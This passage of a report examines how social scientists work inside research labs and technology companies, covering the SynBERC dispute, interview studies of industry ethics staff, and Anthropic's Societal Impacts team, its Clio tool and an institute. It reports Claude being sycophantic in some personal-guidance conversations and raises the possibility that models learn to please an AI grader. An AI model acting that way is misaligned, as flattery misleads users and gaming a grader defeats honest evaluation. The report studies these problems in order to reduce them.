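The partnership broke down in public. The fullest account that quotes both sides is a *New York Times* report by Jennifer Gollan, which the campaign site GMWatch republished as *Lab fight raises U.S. security issues* (2011). It describes Rabinow's job differently, as evaluating the security and ethics of the research and reporting to the centre's top administrators, which is closer to an inspector's role than a partner's.

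In March 2010 the NSF reported that some of the centre's work on security and risk seemed mostly observational and developed too little. It called for a change of leadership. Six months later Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, replaced Rabinow. Rabinow stayed on as a researcher until he resigned in July 2011. Three of Rabinow's doctoral students also left their research posts at the centre.

Rabinow said that he had used memos, papers and private conversations to propose practical ways to improve security and prepare for accidents, and that the centre had mostly ignored his proposals. He worried that someone could order harmless-looking stretches of DNA from commercial suppliers and assemble them into a dangerous virus. He called the biologists' attitude "profoundly irresponsible". Jay Keasling, the centre's director, thought it far-fetched that a terrorist would do this, and the centre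 said that its materials posed no new threat.

Keasling said that Rabinow hadn't done the job, because he had neither explained what he wanted to do nor done it. Kevin Costa, the administrative director, said that Rabinow never wrote a practical handbook that the scientists and the centre's industrial partners could understand. Companies had also asked for advice on what to tell the public in a disaster, and Costa said they never got it. Rabinow replied that his work wasn't hard to understand and that a communication plan wasn't his responsibility.

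Rabinow and Gaymon Bennett later wrote a book about the experience. As Viseu summarises it, they blamed differences in power that nobody would discuss, and pointed out that they were the only people at the centre who depended entirely on its money. They also thought the biologists and the NSF shared a narrow idea of ethics that excluded theirs. They advise others to stay next to such projects instead of inside them.

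Both explanations could be true, since the centre could have been careless about security and Rabinow could have been bad at writing handbooks. Costa came close to combining them when he said that the biologists were waiting for Rabinow to lead while he waited for them to show more enthusiasm. The collaboration seems to have lacked the division of responsibility that Cummings and Kiesler found to be a good predictor of results. Neither side names anyone who had to respond to a security recommendation by a given date or explain why they were rejecting it.

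The NSF's review counts against Rabinow, and the NSF belonged to neither side. But a spokeswoman declined to explain the reasons for the review, and it doesn't settle whether the work did little because Rabinow proposed little or because the biologists adopted little of what he proposed.

Synberc continued after the dispute, and its *Ten years at the genesis of synthetic biology* includes a section on policy and practices among the centre's successes, with entries on responsible innovation and on safeguarding health and the environment. A centre marking an anniversary is bound to list successes, so this is better evidence that the subject continued to receive attention than that the original partnership lasted.

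### Rules for the next collaboration

Social scientists were also hired to work in synthetic biology in Britain. A group of ten, most of whom worked at British universities, tried to work out how to collaborate better with natural scientists and engineers. *Five rules of thumb for post-ELSI interdisciplinary collaborations* (Balmer, Calvert and colleagues, 2016) draws on their more than 48 years of combined experience in such work.

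"Five rules of thumb for post-ELSI interdisciplinary collaborations" first asks both natural and social scientists to experiment with how they work together, since social scientists usually do all the adapting. It then advises them to take risks, reflect together on how the collaboration is going, and be open about goals they don't share. Its last rule is neighbourliness, which means staying close and respecting differences without pretending to agree.

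Much of this advice is sensible but would be hard to enforce, though a few parts could go into a contract. Before awarding a grant, funders should get commitments from the scientists, including time for the joint work, and they should never let anyone add social science at the last minute. Social scientists should usually refuse late invitations. Funders and universities should also protect the people most at risk, junior researchers on grants that natural scientists control. Viseu was in almost exactly this situation.

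Some researchers disagree with the rule about unshared goals and argue that it can be better to keep part of one's purpose to oneself. Balmer and colleagues accept that frankness may end a collaboration, but say that concealment becomes unbearable over a long one. SynBERC gives them some support, because its two sides apparently discovered only after several years how differently they understood the job. An embedded psychologist at an AI company who privately doubts the whole training method would face the same choice about whether to be frank, with a manager who decides on promotions.

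The rules come from experience, and nobody has tested whether teams that follow them do better.

### The three projects side by side

| Test | Genome programme (separate) | Cornell facility (embedded) | SynBERC (joint) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uptake | Some laws and research rules, often after many years | No technical change that Viseu reports | Little, by Rabinow's account |
| Research quality | A new field of study, with complaints about speculation | The host valued a database over ethnography | The NSF found some of the work too passive |
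| Independence | Universities employed the researchers, but the director could overrule the working group | Low | Low while the centre paid |
| Durability | Grants for over thirty years, the working group for about seven | One person for three years | Rabinow replaced in 2010 |
| Careers | Training posts and a recognised field | Viseu left for a permanent-track post | Rabinow stayed a professor, but three students left their posts |

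The separate programme did best on most of these tests, including uptake, where in theory it should have been weak. But it had far more money and time than the other two. It might be fairer to compare them with its first three years, when it had many new grants and a task force's recommendations for a bill that later failed.

Its influence also came through Congress, the courts and NIH's own rules, which can bind a laboratory from outside, whereas Viseu and Rabinow had to persuade the people they worked alongside. A separate unit of social scientists at an AI developer would have no such outside means of influence unless the law or the company's board provided one.

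In all three projects, the social scientists lost when they disagreed with the director. Andrews had the backing of a national programme, Viseu had a desk near the cleanroom and Rabinow led a core line of research, but none of them could make the organisation respond. This is consistent with the Columbia board's view that a separate office needs its own authority. We would also expect this pattern in cases that became known because of a quarrel, and less may have been written about partnerships that went smoothly.

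Social scientists wrote most of these accounts. The scientists' side comes down to a few remarks from Collins and some paragraphs about SynBERC in a newspaper. The director at Cornell might remember the training videos differently. There is also a bias in the other direction, because Viseu says people mostly talk about their failures at conferences instead of publishing them. She waited eight years after leaving to publish her own account, until she thought it was safe for her career and her former colleagues. Christopher Kelty, an anthropologist in Los Angeles, told her he had started a database of names because so many social scientists in similar posts had written to him with concerns.

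### How much carries over to a company or a state institute

In each of these projects, a public funder or Congress required the social science. After 1993 the law required NIH to spend at least 5 per cent on it, and the NSF would have noticed if SynBERC had dropped the subject. Social scientists are less secure in a company that pays for them voluntarily, because it can stop. But laboratories that took on social scientists because a funder told them to may have wanted them less than a company that chose to hire them. Viseu got the impression at her interview that employing someone like her hadn't been the director's idea.

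Universities also protected the people who complained. Rabinow could attack SynBERC in a national newspaper and remain a professor at Berkeley, and Viseu could publish from another university. An employee of an AI company may have signed a confidentiality agreement and have no other employer. The public record of a dispute like SynBERC's would then be less complete, and might contain only the company's side.

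Companies have an advantage over academic centres because their managers can give orders. SynBERC's laboratories belonged to several universities, and it was unclear who could have made them adopt a security plan. The head of a technical team at a developer could require a written answer to the psychologist's concerns for every new training method. Whether uptake is easier in a company therefore depends a great deal on whether that manager wants it.

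State institutes look more like the genome programme. They have public money and a public purpose, but their directors also answer to people with other priorities. A fixed share of the budget would not settle what a social science unit may publish without the director's consent, and the ELSI working group's history suggests writing that down early.

The case closest in subject to AI safety is embedded ethics in medical AI, which McLennan and colleagues propose as a partnership. People at SynBERC also hoped for a partnership, so a hospital or company that adopts the idea should decide beforehand who must respond when the ethicist finds a problem, and how quickly.

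The largest difference between these cases and AI safety may be the technical staff's goal. Researchers could sequence DNA, run a cleanroom and engineer microbes without a social scientist, who could look like an expense or a delay. An AI safety team is trying to find out whether a system is safe, and if its method relies on human judgement, a psychologist's evidence that people judge poorly helps answer that question. Viseu's experience should be a better guide for a product team with a launch date than for such a team.

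## Interviews with people who do ethics and responsibility work in technology companies

Researchers have rarely asked social scientists at the leading AI developers how their roles work. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of five years of studies, calls for research inside OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, and warns that findings from other technology companies may not apply there. Current and former research scientists from frontier AI companies have been willing to talk anonymously, as in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), but those interviews were about whether AI will take over AI research.

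For now, the best evidence comes from a 2026 study of AI safety and ethics researchers, most of them at universities, and four older studies of people who worked on "responsible AI" in technology companies.

### What safety researchers think of research on people

Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17 of them. They recruited mainly through the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Thirty-two of those surveyed did technical research, 26 studied AI's interaction with society, 25 worked on governance and 10 on ethics. Only one interviewee worked in industry, so the study is a better guide to the colleagues a social scientist would have than to how a company would treat a social scientist.

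All the groups that Bo and colleagues compared wanted to do more research on people than they currently did. But technical researchers collaborated across disciplines the least and were less convinced that research on people was useful. Respondents rated how well different methods would address four risks, ranging from the loss of human skills to human extinction. For a serious present-day risk, researchers who study AI and society rated methods involving people 0.74 points higher than methods without them. Based on the study's estimates, the gap for technical researchers is about 0.4 points, and it falls to about 0.1 if the serious risk is still in the future. Many safety organisations work mainly on serious future risks, so a psychologist there may have to explain why studying people is worthwhile.

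The sceptics have some good reasons. A governance researcher called existing trials of people using AI poorly designed, and the interviewee from industry pointed out that companies update models too often to test each version on people. Studies of people are also expensive. One researcher had to drop a $300,000 neuroscience study of people working with AI after losing a grant, while another put the cost of a typical computational paper at under $1,000. An embedded psychologist whose experiments come out of the engineers' budget will constantly have them compared with cheaper computational work, which is an argument for giving joint teams and separate units their own money for research on people.

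Several junior researchers also had supervisors who discouraged such work. One doctoral student planned to "shoehorn in" the questions that mattered to them while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. An embedded social scientist with an unsympathetic manager might do the same.

Respondents rated effects on their careers as a minor barrier, at 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.6 for lack of time and 2.3 for lack of funding. This is surprising because, in the publication records, work across distant fields slows people down. However, anyone who had already left the field over career worries was not among the respondents.

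A more practical obstacle is that companies and non-profits often have no formal ethics review for experiments on people. A manager at one non-profit gets round this by funding university students to do the research. A joint team at an AI developer that wants to run debate experiments would need its own review board or a university partner.

### Four studies inside technology companies

For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed 17 people and did fieldwork in the technology industry. The interviewees worked or had worked at companies with more than 1,000 employees and large offices in California. Most had a technical background. Metcalf and colleagues call them "ethics owners" because in company slang someone who "owns" a task is responsible for it across the organisation.

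For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations in late 2019. Ten had studied social science, seven law and policy, and one economics, so most would count as social scientists in this report. But Rakova and colleagues left out anyone whose job was purely research, which is the kind of job a safety organisation would probably offer.

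Ali, Christin and colleagues contacted more than 150 people for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) and interviewed 25, mostly current or former ethics staff at large companies. Many of those who declined mentioned confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers.

*Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness in Industry Practice* (Deng, Yildirim and colleagues, 2023) is based on interviews and workshops with 23 people from 17 companies. Data scientists and people who study or design for users were the largest groups, and all of them had already worked on fairness with colleagues in other roles.

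All the interviewees volunteered, and few if any worked on AI safety. The samples could make companies look worse than they are, because people with a grievance have more reason to talk. They could also make companies look better, because the people with the worst stories may have signed the strictest confidentiality agreements. None of the four studies measured whether a product changed because of someone's work. The studies are useful for learning how such work goes wrong, but not for estimating how often it does.

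### What was common and what people hoped for

Rakova and colleagues sorted what they heard into common practices, practices that a few organisations had begun, and hopes for the future:

| | Common | Emerging | Hoped for |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the company acts | After bad press or pressure from regulators | Before problems appear, through reviews and training | Routinely, with tools for anticipating risks |
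| How it measures success | Revenue, clicks and new users | Company-wide ways to evaluate AI risks | Effects on society count in product targets and staff reviews |
| Who is accountable | Often nobody | Several teams, sometimes with a review board | Every product team, with a review before release |
| How it settles conflicts | Individuals use their own judgement and contacts | Rigid incentives discourage people from raising them | Leaders apply the company's stated values |

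The emerging practices were mostly improvements, but the way companies settled conflicts was an exception. Some companies had formal incentives that rewarded complicated technical solutions whether or not anyone needed them. Under these incentives, a psychologist who fixes a problem by rewording a question for the human raters would get less credit than an engineer who builds a new model to correct the answers.

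Fourteen of the 26 interviewees worked on responsible AI alone, and 11 did it as volunteers on top of their official jobs. In several cases, the company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models that were about to be deployed. Interviewees wanted their companies to make this work part of somebody's job and to have a process for acting on the results.

### Depending on goodwill

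Ali and colleagues call their interviewees "ethics entrepreneurs", because they had to build support for their work themselves. Most product teams were friendly, but that didn't oblige them to do anything, and the ethics staff usually had no authority to insist.

One man, whom the study calls Dave, would find out who had the most influence in a team before deciding whom to invite to a presentation. A doctoral student called Ayesha, who had worked at several companies, worried about messaging engineers too often. Understandably, ethics staff put more effort into the teams that cared and sometimes gave up on those that didn't, but the teams they helped most may have needed it least.

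Relationships like these also break easily. Companies often reorganised their teams, and one intern, James, had three bosses in three months. He couldn't find out what earlier staff had learned, which might have saved him from repeating projects others had tried.

The personal risk could be considerable. Dave had started the AI ethics work at his previous company and left because he expected to find a serious problem just before or after a launch and have to act as a whistleblower without protection. He said people in that position are often too junior to make such decisions. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of people who attack generative AI systems to find their faults, lists two participants, aged 19 and 20, who worked on racial and religious bias at a technology company. Ali and colleagues found that speaking up was especially risky for people from marginalised groups,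 who often felt the strongest duty to do it.

Depending on goodwill harms embedded social scientists most. If an embedded social scientist falls out with her engineers, she has no other colleagues to turn to, and a reorganisation can undo years of trust. Seniority helps, since several of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees said people listened to them because of their rank. A laboratory that can afford only one embedded social scientist should therefore probably hire a senior one.

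### Hearing about a product too late

Members of central ethics teams, by contrast, had colleagues but often didn't know what the engineers were doing. They told Ali and colleagues that product teams often consulted them after training a model and shortly before launching it. By then, acting on a serious objection meant missing the deadline, and product managers controlled the time and money needed to fix anything. Consultations went much better when the product was still an idea. Gabriel, who had a background in philosophy, thought early contact would remove most of the anger that late suggestions caused.

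Some teams never sought help from their company's ethics specialists. Siva, a director at a large technology company, said he hadn't needed its fairness team because the company was well managed and such problems rarely came up, though academics had repeatedly criticised the algorithms in his part of the company for racial bias. Ali and colleagues also contacted ten product managers they knew at large companies. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible AI or AI ethics team at their own company. The sample is tiny and drawn from personal contacts, but if it is at all typical, many engineers couldn't consult the central team because they didn't know it existed.

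Late or missing consultation is mainly a problem for a separate unit, because an embedded colleague would have heard about the product months earlier. *Owning Ethics* also reports that engineers sometimes decided whether a possible harm was technically realistic, so they could dismiss an objection that nobody else could check. This is another reason to give a separate unit its own engineers.

It was often unclear where ethics staff should sit in a company. Metcalf and colleagues' interviewees disagreed about whether they should report to a technical executive or to someone who deals with the outside world, such as the chief lawyer. Many existing departments, including legal, policy and research, already did similar work, and ethics staff tended to get whatever was left over.

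A few companies in the study by Ali and colleagues required an impact assessment at the start of each product. If the assessment showed a sensitive use, a committee had to approve the product. The staff who described this process mostly liked it.

Where no such rule existed, people sometimes added their work to an existing requirement. A data scientist in the study by Deng and colleagues had repeatedly tried to get the company to adopt a fairness checklist. Then a teammate suggested adding the questions to a privacy questionnaire that every product team already had to complete before launch. Once the questions were added, people from other teams began to ask how they could work on fairness. The data scientist still doubted that the arrangement would last without more money from the company's leaders. Everyone who described this tactic worked at a company with at least 25,000 employees, where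 the privacy rules were well established. An AI developer could similarly add questions about users to the safety tests it runs before releasing a model.

A form can also make things worse. Metcalf and colleagues worry that a completed checklist gives the illusion that ethics "has been done". Some of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed said that a checklist changes little by itself, but valued it because it alerted an expert who could then talk to the team. The separate unit therefore needs enough staff to read the forms and follow them up.

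### Work that doesn't count

Product teams often had one main target, such as the number of monthly users, and managers judged people by how much they contributed to it. James worked at a company that made money by keeping people engaged. To justify slowing its product down, he had to show that the company would otherwise lose even more money. He never saw evidence that strong while he was there.

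Most of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed named the lack of suitable measures as one of their biggest problems. Many had to describe their work in terms of clicks or customers. In the meetings that Metcalf and colleagues attended, ethics owners nearly always ended up discussing how to get some measure of ethics into annual staff reviews.

A product manager in the study by Deng and colleagues invented a 1-to-10 score for models and gave low marks to those that came without a fairness analysis, because "Engineers, they just don't like low scores". Others used figures in the same way but worried that they poorly represented the harm itself.

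This problem is worst for embedded staff, whose promotion depends on the technical team's targets. It can also affect a joint team if the head judges everyone by the engineers' standards. A separate unit can choose its own measures for its staff, but an engineer who misses a target because they took the unit's advice will still be penalised.

The need to translate results into product metrics such as clicks should matter less for experiments on people inside a training method, because these produce numbers that engineers already want. An example would be a new set of instructions that raises the accuracy of human judges from 70 to 80 per cent. Work on which values a model should follow is much harder to quantify. In the study by Ali and colleagues, engineers responded to fairness tools by asking whether the threshold was 80 or 85 per cent, and there was often no clear answer.

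### Translating for free

Deng and colleagues use "bridging" to mean helping people in different roles understand each other. A data scientist worked with user researchers on a glossary that explained fairness measures with examples from healthcare. A product manager turned some regular team meetings into sessions where engineers and user-facing staff compared how they evaluated the same product. At a small consultancy, an engineer who kept getting the same questions wrote an introduction to AI fairness in their spare time, and the company later gave it to every new employee.

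Most employers didn't count this work in annual reviews, and colleagues underestimated how much of it was necessary. When a designer scheduled another workshop on fairness, a data scientist asked whether they hadn't already got the answer at the last one. Another participant described being left to turn the discussion into principles the team could use after engineers walked out of meetings.

Engineers did much of the translating, so this work doesn't fall only on social scientists. A joint team has the most to lose if the work goes unrewarded, because its members need to understand each other before they can choose a question together. An embedded social scientist may need less translation overall but is likely to do most of it alone. A separate unit can pay a liaison to do it. Deng and colleagues recommend that companies count translation in performance targets and write it into job descriptions,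 which either a joint team or a separate unit could do.

Translating ethical concerns into product terms can also change what people are willing to say. Kate, a doctoral student in the study by Ali and colleagues, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams. She told them she was there to help make a better product, because everyone could support that. This approach seems to have worked, but it would be hard to use the same argument against building the product at all.

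Metcalf and colleagues saw this across the industry. They describe three beliefs that shaped ethics work: that talented people can handle any problem, that technology can solve social problems, and that the market rewards the best solutions. Ethics staff who accepted these beliefs produced toolkits and checklists that engineers found easy to use. They found it harder to question the company's business, although nearly all the interviewees said outside pressure was a main reason their jobs existed. This resembles the service relation between disciplines. An embedded social scientist is probably most at risk of falling into this role, because she hears these beliefs from her manager and colleagues every day.

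### Who should be able to stop a project?

Rakova and colleagues took their early findings to a workshop at a machine learning conference, where 13 groups of four to six people discussed how to improve an invented AI company. Several groups wanted people at many levels of the company to be able to veto a project, with nobody able to overrule them. Individual employees would have this power through whistleblower protection. Internal committees drawn from several disciplines, board members and outside investors would also have it.

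The groups also recommended combining pressure from inside and outside the company, and setting up better channels between staff and leaders, such as regular open meetings. They thought these changes would work best together, since employees won't speak frankly at an open meeting if they can lose their jobs for it.

These proposals came from people who chose to attend a session on responsible AI, and the workshop did not test them. Giving many people an absolute veto would stop more harmless projects. If five people or committees can each stop a project, and each independently makes the mistake of stopping one harmless project in twenty, together they will stop about 23 per cent of harmless projects. A company might accept that for models that could do serious harm, but probably not for every new feature. A single technical authority, as the Columbia board proposed, would avoid this problem,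 but much would then depend on that authority's judgement.

A veto would help a separate unit more than any other remedy here, because product managers would have a strong reason to consult the unit before spending a year on a product. A veto would be much less useful to an embedded social scientist, who would have to use it against her own manager's project. A protected right to refer the project to a committee that her manager doesn't control would help her more.

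## Reports from Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Hayden Field's *It’s their job to keep AI from destroying everything* (2025), an article for The Verge, is probably the fullest account of social research inside a leading AI developer. It covers Anthropic's Societal Impacts team, which studies how the company's AI model, Claude, affects people. Field interviewed members of the team and visited the San Francisco office. Press staff stayed with Field throughout the visit and refused a request to see or photograph the team's desks. Employees had little reason to criticise the company under those conditions, so their complaints are better evidence than their praise.

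### From one person to nine

Deep Ganguli started the team alone, when Anthropic was still purely a research laboratory. He had been research director at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, recruited him with a brief that ranged from personal conversations to geopolitics. Esin Durmus joined in February 2023, a month before Claude's launch. By December 2025 the team had nine members in a company of more than 2,000 people.

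The team had its own head and chose most of its own projects, so it was a separate unit. It also had its own engineers, including Miles McCain, who built the tool it relied on most. Much of the team's work was measuring how people use deployed systems, and the predicted arrangement for that work was a separate unit with its own engineers. The team's history is therefore a fairly good test of the prediction.

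It is weaker evidence about what happens to social scientists, because it's hard to say how many of the nine would count as social scientists. Durmus came with an interest in computer science and linguistics, Kunal Handa had studied how babies learn concepts, and Saffron Huang had founded a non-profit that sought public input into decisions about AI. Of these three, Handa might count. Ganguli likes the mixture, which he calls "team science" because people with different training work on one problem. He contrasts it with universities, where people with the same training often work on different problems.

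Ganguli also had to compete with universities for staff. Handa and Huang were both choosing between Anthropic and graduate school at MIT. Ganguli asked what they wanted to do in their doctorates, and told them they could do it at Anthropic with help from engineers, designers and product managers. Their main worry was that they might have less freedom at Anthropic than at a university to publish findings that made AI companies look bad. He replied that, in his experience, his team could publish such findings.

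### Near the safety staff, far from the chief executive

Executives rarely assigned the team its projects. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, once messaged Ganguli to suggest studying the economic effects of AI, unaware that the team was already discussing how to do it. The work became the Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks how people use Claude across the United States and the world. The team could choose its own questions, but in this case the person with the most power to act on the answers didn't know what it was planning.

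Ganguli did most of the talking to executives. He met one-on-one with Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, once a month, but did not speak to Amodei regularly. Other team members presented results to leadership only occasionally. If Ganguli had left, the team would have lost most of its influence on senior decisions, at least for a while.

Contact with the trust and safety team was easier. Its staff sat a couple of rows of desks away from Societal Impacts, which could send them concerns through a shared message channel. In late 2024 the two teams studied how people might misuse Claude in elections. Societal Impacts built the testing software and ran the tests periodically, and the trust and safety team used the results to decide what to work on first.

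This was modest uptake, and nobody had to change teams. Having desks close together presumably helped, as did a shared task and a clear division of responsibility.

### How Clio became part of safety monitoring

The team's clearest success began with not knowing how people used Claude. Before Claude's launch, the team tested models and tried to anticipate how people would use them. Then thousands of people, and later millions, began using Claude, and the team couldn't see what they were using it for. Reading their conversations would have answered the question but compromised their privacy.

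After consulting Anthropic's engineers and outside civil society groups, the team settled on a compromise, a tool called Clio that groups conversations by subject and shows staff the groups. Large groups include writing video scripts and developing web applications, and smaller ones include dream interpretation and disaster preparedness.

McCain and his colleague Alex Tamkin then worked with the safeguards team to check Anthropic's safety monitoring, using Clio to look for harmful or inappropriate uses. Among other things, they found a network of bots that used the free version of Claude to write spam for search engines. Anthropic's classifiers, programs that label conversations as harmful or harmless, had missed it.

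A classifier could miss something like this. In a hypothetical case, different accounts send five thousand almost identical requests for an article about cheap luggage. Each request looks innocent on its own, so someone has to see them together to notice the pattern.

The team published its findings, including the failures of the existing system. Anthropic stepped up its detection of coordinated misuse and, according to McCain, made Clio an "important part of our safety monitoring stack". Other teams also began using Clio to check how well safeguards and reinforcement learning were working.

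This meets the strict definition of uptake, because a research question led to a tool, then to a finding and a change in monitoring. McCain built Clio and so isn't a neutral source, and Field gives no figures for how much misuse it has stopped. But several teams keep using the tool, which they probably wouldn't do unless they found it useful.

It was also an easy case. The safeguards team already wanted to find misuse, and acting on the results didn't mean delaying a launch or telling colleagues that their model was a mistake. The team adopted software, which engineers know how to use. Interviews that pointed to the same problem might have had less influence.

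Clio also leaves out much of what a psychologist or sociologist would want to know. It can show that people ask Claude for career advice, but not whether they take it or whether it helps. McCain said this left the team guessing about the effect on society. Ganguli wanted to add surveys and interviews, which he described as doing more "social science research".

### A wish for more influence on models

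Most of the team told Field that they wanted Anthropic to use their research more to improve its models and its products, such as the consumer chatbot and the programming tool Claude Code. Ganguli and Kaplan often spent their monthly meetings discussing how to do this.

The team spoke with press staff present, so its most informative statement is that its work didn't reach the models as often as it wanted. This happened even though it had good data, friendly neighbouring teams and, by Ganguli's account, full support from the leadership. One possible explanation is the team's distance from training decisions, which other people made. Another is that its nine members had too much to do. Most of them complained about a lack of time, and Tamkin described having to talk to twelve people and fix twenty errors to get a single report ready. Finishing public reports would have left the team little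 time to persuade product managers.

### The Anthropic Institute

In March 2026 Anthropic announced an institute that would combine Societal Impacts with Economic Research, which tracks AI's effects on jobs and the wider economy, and the Frontier Red Team, which tests the limits of what its models can do. Clark became its head. Field reported in *Anthropic is launching a new think tank amid Pentagon blacklist fight* that the institute would start with about 30 staff. Clark expected the number to double every year, which would make it about 120 by March 2028.

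Clark was still in charge of the institute in November 2026, according to Expansión's *Dario Amodei no creó Anthropic solo* (2026). Anthropic lists the institute's four main research areas as jobs and the economy, threats to society, how AI systems behave in use, and the use of AI to develop more AI. At the launch it was also starting a group on AI and the law under Matt Botvinick, a former research director at Google DeepMind. The Public Policy team, which argues for Anthropic's positions in government, stayed outside the institute and got its own head.

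The institute is a separate unit with both economists and engineers on staff, so the economists don't have to borrow an engineer from a product team for every study. Having a founder, Clark, in charge should also help, as seniority did for ethics staff at other technology companies. He can probably get the institute's findings heard more easily than an outsider could. But he is also a senior executive of the company whose products the institute studies, so he has more reason than an outsider to worry about how the findings make the company look.

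Nobody has reported whether the merger made engineers more likely to use the research. The best evidence of a change in a model is a study that came out seven weeks after the merger, and some of the work on it must have begun before the merger or soon after.

### From conversations to training data

In Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), researchers including Ganguli, Durmus, Huang and McCain looked for sycophancy, which means agreeing with people or praising them too readily. For example, Claude might say someone's partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side of a quarrel.

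The sample was a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026. About 639,000 remained after filtering for unique users, and some 38,000 of those were requests for personal guidance, such as whether to leave a job. A classifier judged Claude sycophantic in 9 per cent of the guidance conversations, but in 38 per cent of those about spirituality and 25 per cent of those about relationships.

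The researchers chose relationships because people asked about them more often. Relationships made up 12 per cent of the guidance conversations and about a third of the sycophantic ones (0.12 × 0.25 ÷ 0.09). People also pushed back most on this subject, in 21 per cent of conversations against an average of 15 per cent elsewhere. Across all subjects, Claude was sycophantic twice as often when people pushed back.

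The researchers then identified the ways people pushed back, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or giving a lot of one-sided detail, and wrote artificial conversations with the same patterns. Claude gave two answers to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave. Anthropic used this material to train Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview.

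The researchers tested the new models by having them continue real conversations in which an older model had been sycophantic, which users had shared as feedback. This is a hard test because Claude tends to stay consistent with what it seems to have said already. In relationship guidance, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as the previous version, Opus 4.6, and it also improved on other subjects.

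This is a stronger case than Clio, since a study of users led to new training data for a major model. It is less certain that the data caused the improvement. Many things change from one model to the next, and the researchers write that they can't make causal claims without a comparison. Claude also graded the answers in training and, with some human checks, in the study, so the new models may partly have learned to write answers that a Claude grader scores highly. Anthropic could test this by training two copies of a smaller model, one with the new data and one without, and asking people to rate the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

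Tamkin, one of the 24 people credited with the study, had moved to the alignment team by the end of 2025. He may have done his part before the move. If not, this is a small example of rotation working as intended, because he kept working with his old colleagues after joining a technical team.

### Who gets the job in between?

Anthropic has also tried to hire someone to do this kind of work as a regular job. The post, *Research Scientist, Societal Impacts* (now closed), was in a "Models Research Pod". The researcher would study how people use Claude, build tests of its behaviour, and work with the teams that train it to turn the findings into improvements.

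This is close to a liaison post, but Anthropic wanted an engineer or data scientist. Applicants needed experience with machine learning systems, while earlier research on societal impacts was "a plus but not required". Anthropic also preferred people who could take direction over those with their own research agenda. A sociologist who had spent ten years studying how people take advice would have struggled to get an interview, despite knowing a lot about the subject of the guidance study.

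There is a good argument for hiring this way, since someone who can't run the training software has to ask for help at every step. But a team made up only of people who can run it may be better at fixing a known fault, like sycophancy, than at noticing that it has misunderstood what good advice is. The guidance study leaves that question open. Two people, one from each background, would cost more but might do both jobs better. The notice shows only what Anthropic was looking for, and the person it hired may have had a different background.

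### A philosopher in charge of Claude's character

Amanda Askell, who wrote the 2019 paper on social scientists with Geoffrey Irving, has a doctorate in philosophy. She leads the team that shapes Claude's character and is the main author of Claude's constitution. In the W Magazine interview *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?*, she describes her work as mostly teaching models what it is to be good.

This hardly fits the embedded arrangement, because the philosopher runs the team instead of reporting to an engineer. Her influence is also easy to trace, at least through her writing. One copy of Claude used the document she had written to grade another copy's relationship advice.

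The prediction for deciding on values was that a joint team would draft and test, and people outside it would make the disputed choices. Anthropic seems to have the first part of this. It asked philosophers, legal scholars, AI researchers and two Catholic priests for comments on the constitution, and Askell wants to include many more religious and political groups. Anthropic had earlier compared the constitution with rules that members of the public drew up. But commenting on a document is different from deciding what goes into it, and Askell gives no sign that any outsider could overrule the company.

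She does give a good example of what a wider range of readers can notice. Someone pointed out to her that Claude avoids mentioning religion when it talks to people about grief unless they bring it up first. Many religious people would find it helpful if Claude acknowledged that their tradition might matter to them. A team of engineers could test Claude for a long time without seeing this as a fault.

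### Can economists change the technology?

Anthropic's economists mostly publish for people outside the company. Anthropic describes their purpose as helping policymakers and the public understand and prepare for AI's economic effects. In September 2026 they released a model that lets users choose assumptions about AI and see the projected effects on the American economy by 2030. NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the* (2026) reports that in the model's extreme scenario nearly 14 per cent of workers lose their jobs to AI and fewer than half of them find new ones. The economists did not say which scenario was most likely.

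They are meant to influence the company as well. In its job advertisement for a colleague, *Research Economist, Economic Research*, Anthropic said the work would inform its business and product decisions. One of the institute's first hires was Zoë Hitzig, who had studied AI's social and economic effects at OpenAI before leaving over its plans for advertising. Anthropic hired her to connect its economic research to the training and development of models. She is a liaison in this report's terms, and few posts at an AI developer have been so explicitly about bringing social science into training.

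Six months later, at a Harvard forum on 23 September, Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, said his team wanted to test whether the company could steer its technology towards helping workers instead of replacing them. Economists call this directed technical change. The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026) quotes him as saying, "I don't actually know if it's possible or not".

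The moderator, the economist Jason Furman, asked whether a model that did his research assistant's work would help a worker or replace one. McCrory said it would do both, since Furman would get more done and the assistant would lose the work. An engineer who wants to train a model to help workers therefore has to decide whether to count the effect on Furman or on the assistant. The model's conversation with Furman would look like a success and wouldn't show that the assistant had lost work.

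Sycophancy was much easier to work on than effects on employment, because researchers could recognise it in a single conversation, grade two answers and train on the better one. An answer's effect on employment depends on what thousands of employers do later. A joint team of economists and engineers might still find something it can change, such as how often a coding tool explains its work to junior programmers, but the team would have to follow people at work to know whether the change helped them keep their jobs.

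Economists have had a more visible influence on what Anthropic says in public. For example, Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work* (2026) cites a labour market study that McCrory co-wrote. In it, the company also says it is working to prevent or minimise job losses. If the steering project fails, keeping that promise will depend mainly on policy and on which products the company decides to sell.

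| Group | Closest arrangement | Best evidence of uptake |
|---|---|---|
| Societal Impacts | Separate unit with its own engineers | Clio in safety monitoring, and training data on relationship advice |
| Economics | Separate unit with a liaison to model training | Research cited in company policy, with changes to models still under study |
| Claude's character | Technical team led by a philosopher | The constitution, which Anthropic uses in training |

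### Freedom to publish unwelcome findings

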